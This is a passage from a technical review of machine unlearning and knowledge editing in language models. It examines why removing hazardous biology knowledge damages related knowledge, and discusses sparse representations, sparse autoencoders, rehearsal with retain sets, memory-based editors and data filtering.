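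The hardest problem is that SGTM may have changed more than overlap, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. It also gathers biology knowledge into a small set of weights, so the benefit might come from where the model stores the knowledge. Biology learned by such a small subnetwork may also be easier to erase, in which case unlearning would need fewer or smaller steps to reach the same loss on biology and would do less damage. The overlap measurements come only from the last of the 16 layers, while RMU changed the fifth to seventh. The experiment therefore shows that unlearning does less damage to a model trained to keep subjects apart, and separated representations are a likely reason but not the only possible one.

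### Shared neurons are a poor guide to damage

Overlap can also mean that two subjects use or change the same neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward modules. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, studied this in a model with 4 billion weights. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, in turn on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing. The mathematics score was 66.5 after the mathematics stage, fell to 59.9 after question answering and ended at 57.7.

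The study trained a separate copy of the model on each subject and identified the 10% of neurons in each layer that changed most. For each pair of subjects, it then divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap was below 0.19 for every pair, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. The sets were therefore not independent, but training on different subjects had mostly changed different neurons. The cosine similarity between the full gradients for mathematics and question answering also stayed near zero during joint training. Someone relying on either measure would have expected little damage.

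The result was different for the neurons that each subject used most. By the same calculation, their overlap was 0.52 for mathematics and question answering, the pair with the worst damage, and below 0.30 for creative writing and any other subject. Training on one subject can therefore disturb another by changing a few neurons that both use, even if training on the other subject hardly changed them.

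But active neurons don't fully explain the damage either. Code and mathematics mostly changed their shared neurons in the same direction, and training on code improved mathematics. Question answering changed some shared neurons in the opposite direction to mathematics, mainly in early layers. Ding and colleagues recovered 20% of the lost mathematics score by reversing 1.3% of the changes from the question-answering stage, in neurons chosen by shared activity, size of change and conflict in direction. The recovery fell to 10% when they ignored direction, but only to 18% when they ignored shared activity.

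These results come from single training runs on a task other than unlearning, and the gap between 18% and 20% is about 0.1 points on the mathematics score. Still, they agree with the first-order formula, in which the damage depends on the overlap between error signals as well as between representations. They also show how a near-zero inner product between full gradients can be misleading. Conflict in some layers may cancel agreement in others, and once a model has trained well on a subject, its gradient on that subject is small and the second-order term can dominate. A count of shared neurons doesn't measure any of these effects, so its failure is not strong evidence against overlap as a cause.

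### Does it help to know where a model stores a fact?

If damage depends on shared machinery, changing only the weights that hold the dangerous knowledge might limit it, but researchers disagree about whether this works. According to *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), Hase and colleagues (2023) on editing and Lee and colleagues (2025) on unlearning found that success did not depend causally on targeting the weights that localization methods had picked out. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes that location does matter, hypothesizing that edits last longer in the layers where a model looks up a fact than in those where it later extracts the answer.

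Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, which is a problem for both sides. Boglioni and colleagues therefore chose the location in advance. They continued training models with 1 and 7 billion weights on the personal details of invented people, such as email addresses. They split the people into six groups and let each group's texts change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights that could store those details. Three groups became the forget set and three the retain set.

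They then checked whether unlearning changed the right weights. Their metric is the probability that a random weight from the forget set's locations has a higher change score than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored only 0.515, although it suppressed the answers well. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which try to target the relevant parts of the model, did no better. Stronger AlphaEdit settings lowered performance on the forget and retain sets almost equally, because the two sets had a similar structure.

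The researchers also tested GradDiff, a simple method, by giving it the true locations and letting it change only those weights. It scored 0.915, and compared with SimNPO it forgot slightly more, kept more of the retained details and did less harm to general ability. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right, because knowing the location helps but current methods for finding it may be too inaccurate to give that benefit. Part of the advantage may also come simply from changing fewer weights. Boglioni and colleagues point out that an ordinary model may not store a fact in any small set of weights.

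SGTM reserves whole units for biology, which separates both the storage and the representations. LACUNA's masks select individual weights at random, so every unit is likely to have weights from several groups, and the forget and retain facts probably still share many representations. If measurements confirmed this, GradDiff's success with the true locations would mean that separate storage can limit damage even when representations overlap. Some of the fourfold benefit that Wybitul and colleagues found in the SGTM experiment might then come from separating the storage rather than the representations.

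## Do sparser representations limit the damage?

If shared units carry damage from one piece of knowledge to another, a network that uses fewer units for each input should suffer less of it. Consider a layer of $n$ units in which every input activates $k$ of them at random. A unit that is active for one input has a chance of $k/n$ of being active for another, so on average two inputs share

$$k \times \frac{k}{n} = \frac{k^2}{n}$$

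units. With 100 of 1,000 units active, two inputs share ten. With 10 active, they share 0.1, and about 90% of pairs share none. The inner product of such a pair's representations is zero, so a training step on one input does no first-order damage to the other through the weights that read from this layer.

Sparse codes reduce the network's capacity. A layer of 1,000 units has only 1,000 codes if one unit is active per input. With ten active, it has about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$, but at most 100 of them can be used without any two sharing a unit. Sparse codes can also weaken generalization, which depends on the same overlap that makes forgetting possible. A lookup table shares nothing between entries, so storing one never erases another, but the table has no output for an input it hasn't stored.

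The calculation also assumes that codes are random. Related texts tend to activate the same units, so the codes for a dangerous virus and a harmless one probably share far more than $k^2/n$ units. Sparsity may therefore protect distantly related knowledge much better than closely related knowledge.

### Activation sharpening

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, looked for a compromise between a lookup table and an ordinary network. The method, activation sharpening, adds a step to normal training. For each example:

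1. The network computes the activations of its hidden units, which lie between 0 and 1.
2. The algorithm raises each of the $k$ largest activations from $A$ to $A + \alpha(1 - A)$ and lowers each of the others to $A - \alpha A$.
3. It treats these changes as errors and adjusts the weights leading into the hidden layer to produce the sharpened activations.
4. The network then trains on the example's correct output as usual.

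French used $\alpha = 0.2$, so an activation of 0.6 rises to 0.68 if it is among the $k$ largest and falls to 0.48 if it isn't. After many repetitions, each input activates a few units strongly and many others hardly at all.

To test this, French trained a network with eight hidden units on eleven associations, then on a new one, and then tested it on one of the original eleven. The network's first answer was nearly always badly wrong, so French counted how many cycles of retraining it took to recover the association. The average over 20 runs was 330 cycles without sharpening, 81 with one sharpened unit, 53 with two, 175 with three and 326 with four. Relearning was generally faster when the codes overlapped less. Fast relearning is a weaker benefit than not forgetting, though, because someone using an unlearned model needs the right answer without retraining it first.

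The method then failed on a larger problem. French (1994), in *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations*, trained a network with ten hidden units to predict the party of 50 members of the US Congress from their votes. The network then learned ten invented members who voted with one party on six key issues but belonged to the other. With only a few sharpened units, it took longer to relearn the original members than it did without sharpening. With four, it took about as long as without sharpening.

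The average overlap between the two parties' codes was low only because most units were inactive for both. The remaining overlap fell on the few units that carried nearly all the activity. Changing their weights disrupted both parties, and no other active units could compensate. The mavericks, PINT and TINT, and unlearning all pose the same problem, so a low average overlap may be falsely reassuring in unlearning too.

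Sparse representations also had limited capacity. A layer of ten units with one active at a time has only ten codes, too few for fifteen categories. Researchers disagreed about how sharpening affects generalization. At the 1993 workshop that French summarized, Stephan Lewandowsky reported that sharpening reduced interference without harming generalization. French replied a year later that sharpened networks keep the same overall level of output but produce fewer distinct output patterns, so they are worse at telling new inputs apart.

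French's alternative, context biasing, pushes each item's code away from the previous item's code, and pushes harder when the two items' correct outputs differ more. On the voting data, the codes stayed spread across the whole layer, and relearning took less than half as long as in an ordinary network. French concluded that the separation between codes predicts forgetting better than their overlap does.

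### Sparse distributed memory

A much larger layer makes the capacity problem less severe. Sparse distributed memory, which Pentti Kanerva proposed in 1988, typically has a million storage locations and writes each item to about 1,000 of them. By the formula above, two random items share about one location. According to French, interference begins when the memory holds somewhat fewer than 100,000 items. An average location then stores nearly 100 items.

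Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, turned this design into a trainable network. For each input, it keeps only the $k$ most active neurons in a layer and silences the rest, so a training step should change only the neurons that stayed active. They also held every neuron's weight vector at length 1 and removed the bias terms, which stops a few neurons from being among the most active for every input. Training starts with all neurons active and gradually lowers $k$, because otherwise many neurons never activate.

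They taught the network the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs two at a time, without returning to earlier classes. A network that remembers only the last pair scores 20%. With 10,000 neurons, the final scores were:

| Network | Accuracy on all ten classes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 21% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that matter for earlier classes | 65% |
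| Sparse network, 10 neurons active | 71% |
| Sparse network with EWC | 86% |
| Network trained on all classes together | 93% |

Sparse activity alone did not produce this result. A version with 1,000 neurons scored 63%, but only 20% when the researchers dropped the fixed length or put a bias term back in the hidden layer. It scored 23% with Adam, a standard optimizer for language models. Adam's updates include a running average of past gradients, so they keep changing neurons that are inactive for the current input.

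Bricken and colleagues found that a smaller $k$ led to less forgetting, but they note that these sparse layers are less accurate when a network doesn't have to learn in sequence. Their method also relied on fixed inputs from a separate, frozen network. When they trained sparse layers together with the rest of a network, many neurons went unused and the layers no longer protected against forgetting. This is a serious obstacle for language models, where the input to each layer shifts as earlier layers learn.

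### Superposition in language models

Researchers often describe a model's knowledge in terms of features, which are directions in representation space that stand for properties such as "this text is about a virus". A layer with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the storage of more features than that, and it makes some overlap unavoidable. For $N$ directions in $d$ dimensions, with $N$ larger than $d$, the average squared cosine between two different directions is at least

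$$\frac{N - d}{d\,(N - 1)}.$$

Six features in three dimensions must have an average squared cosine of at least 0.2 between pairs, which corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.45. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum is about 0.001, or a typical cosine of 0.03. A large model can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, with slight overlaps between them.

These overlaps do little harm in normal use if each text involves only a few features. As Hu and colleagues point out, earlier research on small networks found more superposition when features were sparser. A model can therefore use its features sparsely and still store them in overlapping directions, so editing one feature may disturb others.

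To see how common such overlaps are, Hu and colleagues took 128 facts and calculated what share of an edit to one fact would leak to each of the others. They did this at every layer of 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families, the largest with 13 billion weights. They found some leakage in every layer of every model. Most shares were close to zero and they averaged out to zero, but a few were very large.

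Some of the largest overlaps were between facts about people or products with similar names. In the first layer of four models, the share of an edit that carried over between the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95. An edit there that makes French the native language of Mayakovsky does the same for Bukovsky. The share between Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 was 1.00 in GPT-J, although different companies make them. Hu and colleagues attribute such pairs to closely related knowledge, but the spelling may matter more. If the keys come from the last token of each name, as ROME's do, names with the same ending would have similar keys in the first layer, which has taken in little context. The damage would then depend on the form of the text as well as its subject, as in Chang and Lee's experiments on unlearning.

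Larger models seem to have less superposition. Hu and colleagues base this on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values are close to the average and a few are extreme. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size within each family and was higher in early layers than in later ones. But it stays the same if every leak doubles, so it doesn't measure how much an edit leaks. Their first-layer plots are better evidence, because the shares themselves are closer to zero in larger models.

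When leaks accumulate over repeated edits, the earliest edits degrade most because every later edit can disturb them. Hu and colleagues expect the interference to grow in proportion to the number of edits, but this may be too pessimistic because the leaked shares average zero. Suppose 10,000 edits of equal size each leak about 1% into the same fact. If the signs of the leaks are random, they mostly cancel, and the fact moves about as far as one direct edit would move it, rather than as far as 100 would.

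Later work has weakened Hu and colleagues' claim that superposition is the fundamental reason why repeated editing fails. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, found that editors overfit the new facts and make the edited weight matrix grow out of proportion, so the edited layer contributes far too much to the model's output. Their editor, ENCORE, stops fitting each fact early and limits this growth. It made 10,000 edits in a row without reducing performance on general tasks. ENCORE isn't designed to remove superposition, so superposition alone does not seem to make repeated editing fail. Tests on general tasks can still miss losses on neighbouring facts, where leaks should show up first. *ROSE* (2026), a paper on editing models that handle both text and images, still describes accumulating interference as a common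 weakness of existing editors.

### Removing knowledge through sparse features

Sparsity can apply to a network's activations, to the updates it receives, or to features that researchers extract after training. Bricken and colleagues' network has sparse activations, meaning that only a few neurons respond to each input. A sparse update changes only a few weights, but a great deal of other knowledge may depend on them. Extracting sparse features from an ordinary model does not separate anything in its weights. Evidence that one kind of sparsity limits damage therefore doesn't show that the others do.

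The usual tool for extracting features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another model's activations. It turns a representation $h$ into a much longer vector $z$ and then reconstructs $h$ from it:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$, and the second term pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Ideally, each nonzero entry stands for one recognizable concept. To suppress a body of knowledge, a developer changes the relevant entries while the model is running. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it works only while the developer controls how the model runs.

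Early results were discouraging. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested sparse autoencoders on WMDP's biology questions with two of Google's Gemma models, each with about 2 billion weights. Setting one biology feature to zero had no noticeable effect on a question that activated it. The model changed its answer only when they forced the feature to about −20, which had little effect on other text. Suppressing 10 to 20 features together removed much more knowledge. But at a similar level of removal, this harmed answers in history, geography, computer science and human aging more than RMU did, although it raised the loss on ordinary web text less.

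Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the features' directions mattered. They used the biology features to decide when to intervene, but pushed the activations in the directions of random features. This removed much less knowledge from one Gemma model but worked just as well on the other. In the second model, the features seem to have mainly detected biology text, and a large push in any direction then disrupted the answer.

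Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, made detection an explicit step. Their method, dynamic guardrails, selects features that are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set. For each new text, it computes the share of tokens that activate at least one of these features. It sets all the selected features to a large negative value only if this share is higher than for 95% of the retain texts.

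Muhamed and colleagues tested a Gemma model on WMDP biology questions that it had originally answered correctly in every ordering of the options. Each method had to keep at least 99% of the model's original score on selected MMLU questions. Under that limit, their guardrails lowered the WMDP score from 100% to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for Farrell and colleagues' method. The MMLU scores were 99.3%, 99.5% and 99.0%, respectively. When Muhamed and colleagues removed the guardrails' detection step and intervened on every text, strong suppression lowered the MMLU score further.

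The MMLU test covered the same four distant subjects that Farrell and colleagues used, so it didn't measure the effect on virology. MUSE is a better test of the effect on closely related knowledge, because the aim is to remove the text of the Harry Potter books while keeping knowledge from a fan encyclopaedia. The guardrails reduced the knowledge score on the books from 33.9 to 1.8, while the encyclopaedia score rose slightly from 35.3 to 37.1. With GradDiff, the scores were 21.6 on the books and 23.7 on the encyclopaedia. This suggests that a good detector can protect closely related material, at least when the developer has examples of it for setting the threshold.

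ARIA, from Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, relies even more on detection. It trains a simple classifier on sparse features and makes the model reply "I don't know" whenever the classifier fires. If $\epsilon$ is the share of harmless inputs that set it off and $U_{\max}$ is the worst possible loss on one input, then

$$\text{average damage} \leq \epsilon\, U_{\max}.$$

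If the classifier raises false alarms on 2% of harmless inputs, the average damage on those inputs is at most 2% of the worst-case damage. This limit applies only to inputs like those used to estimate the false-alarm rate $\epsilon$. If 30% of harmless virology questions trigger the classifier, the average damage on those questions could be fifteen times as large.

In tests on two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, ARIA reduced the score on WMDP's computer security questions to zero and lowered MMLU scores by 0.5 and 1.4 points. Both models had scored only about 36% on MMLU beforehand, so they had little knowledge to lose. On TOFU, where the remaining authors closely resemble the removed ones, the overlap with the correct answers fell from 37.1% to 28.6% for removed authors and from 36.6% to 34.9% for the others. Some false alarms in the security test came from features for answer style,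 such as the opening "The correct answer is", rather than security content.

These results are good evidence for intervening selectively but weaker evidence for using sparse features, because a detector trained on the model's ordinary activations might work just as well.

In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) come closer to testing the features themselves. They trained autoencoders with about 4,000 to 64,000 features and suppressed the ones most specific to each removed TOFU author. Selectivity is the rise in loss on the removed author divided by the rise on the authors to be kept. Overlap is the number of features active for both the removed author and the kept authors, divided by the number active for either.

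| Model | Selectivity, 4,000 features | Selectivity, 64,000 features | Overlap, 4,000 features | Overlap, 64,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.6 | 3.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.1 | 5.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.1 | 6.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Selectivity rose in the three models where overlap fell, which fits the idea that separate features limit damage. But overlap can't fully explain the rise, because it was almost the same in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large at both sizes, while selectivity rose by about a third in one and fivefold in the other. Even in the best result, for Llama, the damage to the kept authors was about a sixth of the damage to the removed one.

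### Changing only a few memory slots

Sparse memory finetuning changes the model's weights, but only a tiny share of them. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one feed-forward module in a model with 1.3 billion weights with a memory of a million slots. Each token looks up 32 slots in each of four parallel searches. To learn a new fact, the method updates only the slots that the fact uses heavily and other text uses rarely. It scores each slot $i$ by

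$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B| + 1}{b(i) + 1},$$

where $c(i)$ counts how often the new text uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches of general text in a background sample, and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose there are 1,000 background batches. A slot with 1% of the new text's lookups that none of them uses scores 0.069. A slot with 10% of the lookups that 999 of them use scores only 0.0001. The method updates the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

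Lin and colleagues taught language models 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and measured how much their scores fell on a separate set of questions, NaturalQuestions. The score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights of an ordinary model and by 71% with low-rank finetuning (LoRA), which trains small added matrices. With sparse memory finetuning, it fell by only 11% for the same amount of new knowledge. They used a different optimizer for the sparse method, but that method also led to less forgetting when all three used the same one.

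The memory layer alone does not prevent forgetting. The model forgot more when the researchers trained every slot that the new facts used, and much more when they trained the whole memory model. Choosing slots only by how often the new facts used them also did more damage than taking the background text into account. The benefit therefore depends on which weights the update changes as well as how many. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to already trained models and again found little forgetting, while full finetuning severely damaged performance on reasoning tasks.

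These experiments add knowledge, but a developer who wants to remove it could use the same score to find slots that serve the forget set but little else. However, general text contains little virology, so slots that store harmless virology would also look specific to the forget set, and the method would change them. Adding harmless biology texts to the background sample might prevent this. The model never trains on that sample, so it could not relearn removed material from it, as it might from a biology retain set. But if dangerous and harmless facts mostly use the same slots, the developer could safely change only a few.

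## Can rehearsal or separate storage protect what should be kept?

Sparse codes limit interference but generalize somewhat less well. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, brains avoid this trade-off by pairing a fast memory with separate codes and a slow memory with overlapping ones. The theory suggests that someone changing a language model could rehearse old knowledge during the change or store some knowledge separately.

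### Two stores in the brain

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) begins with the effects of damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. Surgeons had removed large parts of it from a patient known as HM, who could then no longer form lasting memories of events. HM also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but older ones seemed intact.

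Animal experiments suggest that memories move out of the hippocampus over time. In two studies, rats that lost their hippocampus within a day of learning something performed at chance when later tested, while those that lost it after a longer delay did much better. The delay could not have helped if the brain simply made one short-lived and one lasting copy at the start.

McClelland and colleagues propose that the hippocampus stores an experience at once and later reinstates it in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Each reinstatement slightly changes the connections there. Activity in the hippocampus is also much sparser than in the neocortex. O'Reilly and Norman explain in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory* that this sparseness reduces the overlap between memories.

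To show why the neocortex should learn slowly, McClelland and colleagues used a network that had learned facts about eight plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly. The network represented the robin and the canary similarly. When they taught it that a sparrow is a bird, mixing this fact with the old ones, the network also gave mostly correct answers about what sparrows can do. A store that kept the code for each item fully separate could not have supported that inference.

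They then taught the network that a penguin is a bird that swims and cannot fly. In focused learning, they trained it only on the penguin. It learned quickly, but it began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. Its answers about birds worsened most, while those about fish improved slightly, because fish do swim. In interleaved learning, they mixed the penguin in with all the old items. The network took much longer to learn about the penguin, but this interfered very little with what it had already learned.

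Small steps matter for another reason too. In one simple learning rule, a connection $w$ tracks how often two units are active together:

$$\Delta w = \epsilon\,(a_i a_j - w).$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations and $\epsilon$ is the learning rate. With $\epsilon = 1$, each example erases everything before it. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, an example contributes only 1% of the new value, so the connection reflects an average over roughly the last hundred examples. A slow learner can therefore pick up what many experiences have in common, but it needs a faster system to remember any one of them.

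An unlearning run without a retain set is focused learning in this sense. The model trains only on the forget set, which corresponds to the penguin, without rehearsing the rest of biology.

### New knowledge that fits the old

Later experiments contradicted the original theory's suggestion that the neocortex learns everything slowly. Rats that had spent weeks learning where to find six flavours of food in an arena learned two new locations in a single session. They still remembered the new locations after researchers removed the hippocampus within 48 hours of that session. In an unfamiliar arena, learning was slow again.

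*What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) updated complementary learning systems theory by giving replay a wider role. In the updated theory, the brain can replay experiences according to its goals instead of how often they happened. Rehearsal therefore involves choosing what to replay as well as how much.

McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020), in *Integration of new information in memory*, explain the rats' fast learning with the same kind of network as before. They taught it about a cardinal with the robin's properties and a trout with the salmon's. The network learned about both animals quickly and with hardly any interference, even without interleaving. It could reuse an existing representation for each new animal, so the error disappeared before training had changed the shared weights much. Learning about the penguin, which combined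 a bird's category with a fish's abilities, again took longer and caused more interference.

A more detailed simulation used a sparrowhawk, which shared one trait with a known hawk and another with a known sparrow, and had one of its own. In focused training, the network quickly reduced its squared error on the sparrowhawk from 9 to 2.5 by treating it as an average bird. Correcting the remaining error required changing weights that were also used for other animals. These changes severely damaged knowledge of the other birds and mildly damaged knowledge of fish, but did not affect knowledge of plants because their representations did not overlap with the sparrowhawk's.

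Interleaving prevented most of the damage but did not speed up learning to tell the three birds apart. The network first learned a compromise between them, and learning the distinction took as long as it would have for a network starting from nothing. This is discouraging for unlearning, because a developer who wants a model to answer questions about one virus but not a similar one needs the model to learn the same kind of distinction. The unlearning target also contradicts what the model knows, so it resembles the penguin more than the cardinal.

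The plants needed no rehearsal, so McClelland and colleagues concluded that interleaving could focus on the branch of knowledge that overlaps with the new item. They call this approach similarity-weighted interleaved learning.

### How much old material needs rehearsing

That approach needed about 2.5 times fewer presentations per pass in the 2020 simulations, but it worked less well on more complex data. Saxena, Shobe and McNaughton revised it in 2022 and tested it on image classifiers in *Learning in deep neural networks and brains with similarity-weighted interleaved learning*. For each class, they averaged the activations in a layer near the output. They chose how many images to replay from each old class using the cosine between its average and the new class's average.

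In one test, a network that knew eight kinds of clothing had to learn to recognize boots. Sneakers and sandals were the most similar old classes. These are the percentages of test images it recognized after training, averaged over ten runs:

| Training images | Images per pass | Boots | Sneakers and sandals | Other old classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots only | 6,000 | 100 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Boots and all old images | 54,000 | 93.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
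| Small sample, all classes equal | 350 | 82.2 | 90.5 | 83.8 |
| Small sample, extra boots, old classes equal | 350 | 93.2 | 78.5 | 80.4 |
| Small sample, extra boots, old classes weighted by similarity | 350 | 93.6 | 90.6 | 83.5 |

Weighted rehearsal matched full rehearsal with less than a hundredth of the images per pass. It took twice as many passes, so the total number of image presentations fell by a factor of 77. In a larger network that learned to recognize trains after 90 other classes, 1,430 images per pass did as well as 45,500. That network's accuracy on similar classes, mostly other vehicles, was 75% under weighted rehearsal and 58% when the old images were spread equally.

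The third row of the table shows, however, that equal rehearsal did not harm sneakers and sandals when boots also got only an equal share, though the network then learned boots less well. The harm came from training heavily on boots without a matching increase in rehearsal of sneakers and sandals. Rehearsal of close neighbours should therefore stay in proportion to training on the new material. Saxena and colleagues used about 1.25 to 1.5 new images for every image of the most similar old class.

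The saving grows with the amount of unrelated knowledge in the network. When the clothing network could also classify the ten handwritten digits, weighted rehearsal reduced total presentations by a factor of 163 instead of 77. A language model contains far more knowledge unrelated to virology, so a small, well-chosen retain set might be enough. But the method needed a full collection of labelled old images to select from, and the network was learning a new class that did not contradict the old ones.

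### The retain set as rehearsal

The retain set serves as rehearsal material in unlearning, so the theory implies that it should concentrate on text that overlaps most with the forget set. RMU's developers instead chose Wikipedia text over biology text.

The amount of such general text seems to matter little. *RA$^2$* (2026) cut a retain set of 500 Wikipedia examples to as few as 25, repeating them to keep the total number of presentations the same. The MMLU score was 56.6% with 500 examples and 56.0% with 25. On questions close to the forget set, one score rose from 41.8% to 51.8% and another fell from 56.3% to 48.4%. The theory predicts roughly this, because general text rehearses little that overlaps with the target, however much of it there is.

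Rehearsing close neighbours of the target can also prevent its removal. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) reports tests of Adaptive RMU, a variant of RMU, with WMDP's biology and computer security retain sets in place of Wikipedia. The method became almost ineffective at removing the target, whichever layer the researchers changed. They note that the forget and retain texts come from the same sources and may contain the same passages. The average single-token overlap score between the two sets was 20.8% in biology and 27.5% in computer security. The researchers also kept the settings they had used with Wikipedia, so a lower weight on the retain set might have allowed more forgetting.

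A small calculation shows why even ideal rehearsal is slow here. Take a linear model that outputs 1 for both a target and a neighbour, whose vectors have length 1 and a cosine of $s$. Train it on both at once, with equal weight, towards 0 for the target and 1 for the neighbour. With small steps on half the squared error, the outputs follow

$$y_{\text{target}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-(1+s)t} + e^{-(1-s)t}\right), \qquad y_{\text{neighbour}} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-(1+s)t} - e^{-(1-s)t}\right),$$

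where $t$ is the step size times the number of steps. With a cosine of 0.3, the target is down to 0.16 at $t = 2$ and the neighbour is still at 0.91. With a cosine of 0.9, they are at 0.42 and 0.60, so the target is only partly forgotten and the neighbour is badly damaged. Not until about $t = 20$ do they reach 0.07 and 0.93.

The model first reaches a compromise between the two items and then separates them at a rate of $1 - s$, much as McClelland and colleagues' network did with its three birds. This calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers. It suggests that a short training run with a closely matched retain set can do badly at both forgetting and retaining, even when a good solution exists. It does not apply when a retain text states the same fact as the forget set, because no amount of training can satisfy both.

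Experiments on language models give similar results. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) tests forget and retain sets with varying similarity to each other, using a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights and a version of TOFU. Unlearning was harder when the two sets were more alike. Only GradDiff and the paper's own method, HAMU-Q, improved both forgetting and retention. Most other methods lost about as much retention as they gained in forgetting, even when the sets were dissimilar.

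Rehearsal can also look more effective than it is when retention is tested on the same questions that the model rehearsed. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) criticizes an existing benchmark for this. The paper's own retain questions range from the target itself to distant topics, and include some that resemble the forget set only in wording or sentence structure. Models that had seemed to forget and retain well had lost a good deal more than the target. Dolgova and Stich's theory predicts this kind of failure.

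The theory therefore seems right about which knowledge needs protection, but its remedy works less well when new training contradicts what the model has already learned. The best retain texts would overlap with the forget set in the model's representations without repeating the forget set's content. Chang and Lee's questions of similar form are one example, although they helped under gradient ascent but not under NPO.

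### Editors with a separate memory

Several model editors leave the original weights alone and put new facts in an added memory, which acts as the fast store. They differ mainly in how they decide whether a query concerns an edit:

- SERAC (2022) keeps a list of edits. A classifier estimates how likely it is that a query falls within the scope of each one. If the likeliest edit passes a threshold, a second, smaller model answers with that edit in its input. Otherwise the original model answers.
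- GRACE (2023) works at one layer. It stores the activation for each edited input, a replacement value and a radius. When a new query's activation falls within the radius of a stored one, the replacement takes over from the layer's normal output.
- WISE (2024) copies one feed-forward weight matrix and trains the edits into the copy. It sends a query to the copy if the copy and the original produce sufficiently different activations for it.
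- Larimar (2024), whose design draws on complementary learning systems, writes each edit into an external memory in one step, without gradient training. A detector decides whether the model should read from that memory for a given query.

Their locality metrics also differ. The SERAC paper reports how much performance drops on queries outside the scope of the edits, and the GRACE paper reports how well the model still does on the data it handled before. The WISE paper counts unrelated prompts whose answers stay the same, while the Larimar paper checks facts about similar subjects. WISE and GRACE both score almost perfectly on unrelated prompts, even after a thousand edits.

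Such scores follow largely from the design. A query routed to the original weights gets exactly the same answer as before, so all collateral damage comes from routing errors. As with ARIA's classifier, these errors are more likely on close neighbours than on unrelated prompts. A router that avoids every false alarm may also miss rewordings of the edited fact. In WISE's tests, for example, GRACE kept unrelated answers intact but usually failed to apply an edit to a rephrased question.

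Routing can also hide knowledge instead of updating it. One such method, GUARD, trains a classifier with the forget set as positive examples and the retain set as negative ones. A retain set is therefore useful even when the weights don't change, because it teaches the classifier which inputs to leave alone. *CURaTE* (2026) presents a method that needs no retain set, on the grounds that collecting one takes too long when removal requests arrive after a model is in use. Other methods needed 6,594 retain examples across the paper's four benchmarks, including 3,800 for TOFU. Developers still need some harmless examples similar to the forget set to measure how often a router blocks them.

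All these methods leave the original knowledge in the weights. This is harmless for an outdated fact, but if the knowledge is hazardous, anyone who has the weights can get at it by running the model without the router. Suppressing sparse features has the same limit.

### Where the comparison with the brain fails

The theory of complementary learning systems explains how to add a memory without losing old ones. But a language model learns hazardous knowledge gradually in pretraining, interleaved with everything else, so this knowledge is in the slow store, where its representations overlap with those of other knowledge. When the patient HM had his fast store removed, he lost recent memories but kept old ones. Deleting a memory added to a language model would likewise leave intact what the model learned in pretraining, including the hazardous knowledge.

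Knowledge in the slow store is also hard to separate, because the overlap that makes the store useful links related knowledge. If a model learned about dangerous and harmless viruses together, what it learned about each probably shaped how it represents the other.

In the rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of learning, the memory was easy to delete because it had not yet reached the neocortex. A developer could get a similar result by deciding before training which knowledge to separate, then either leaving it out of the model or storing it in separate weights.

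### Leaving hazardous texts out of training

Filtering the training data avoids interference, because no later change disturbs what the model has learned. Its collateral damage is the harmless knowledge that the model would have learned from the removed text, whether that text was hazardous or harmless.

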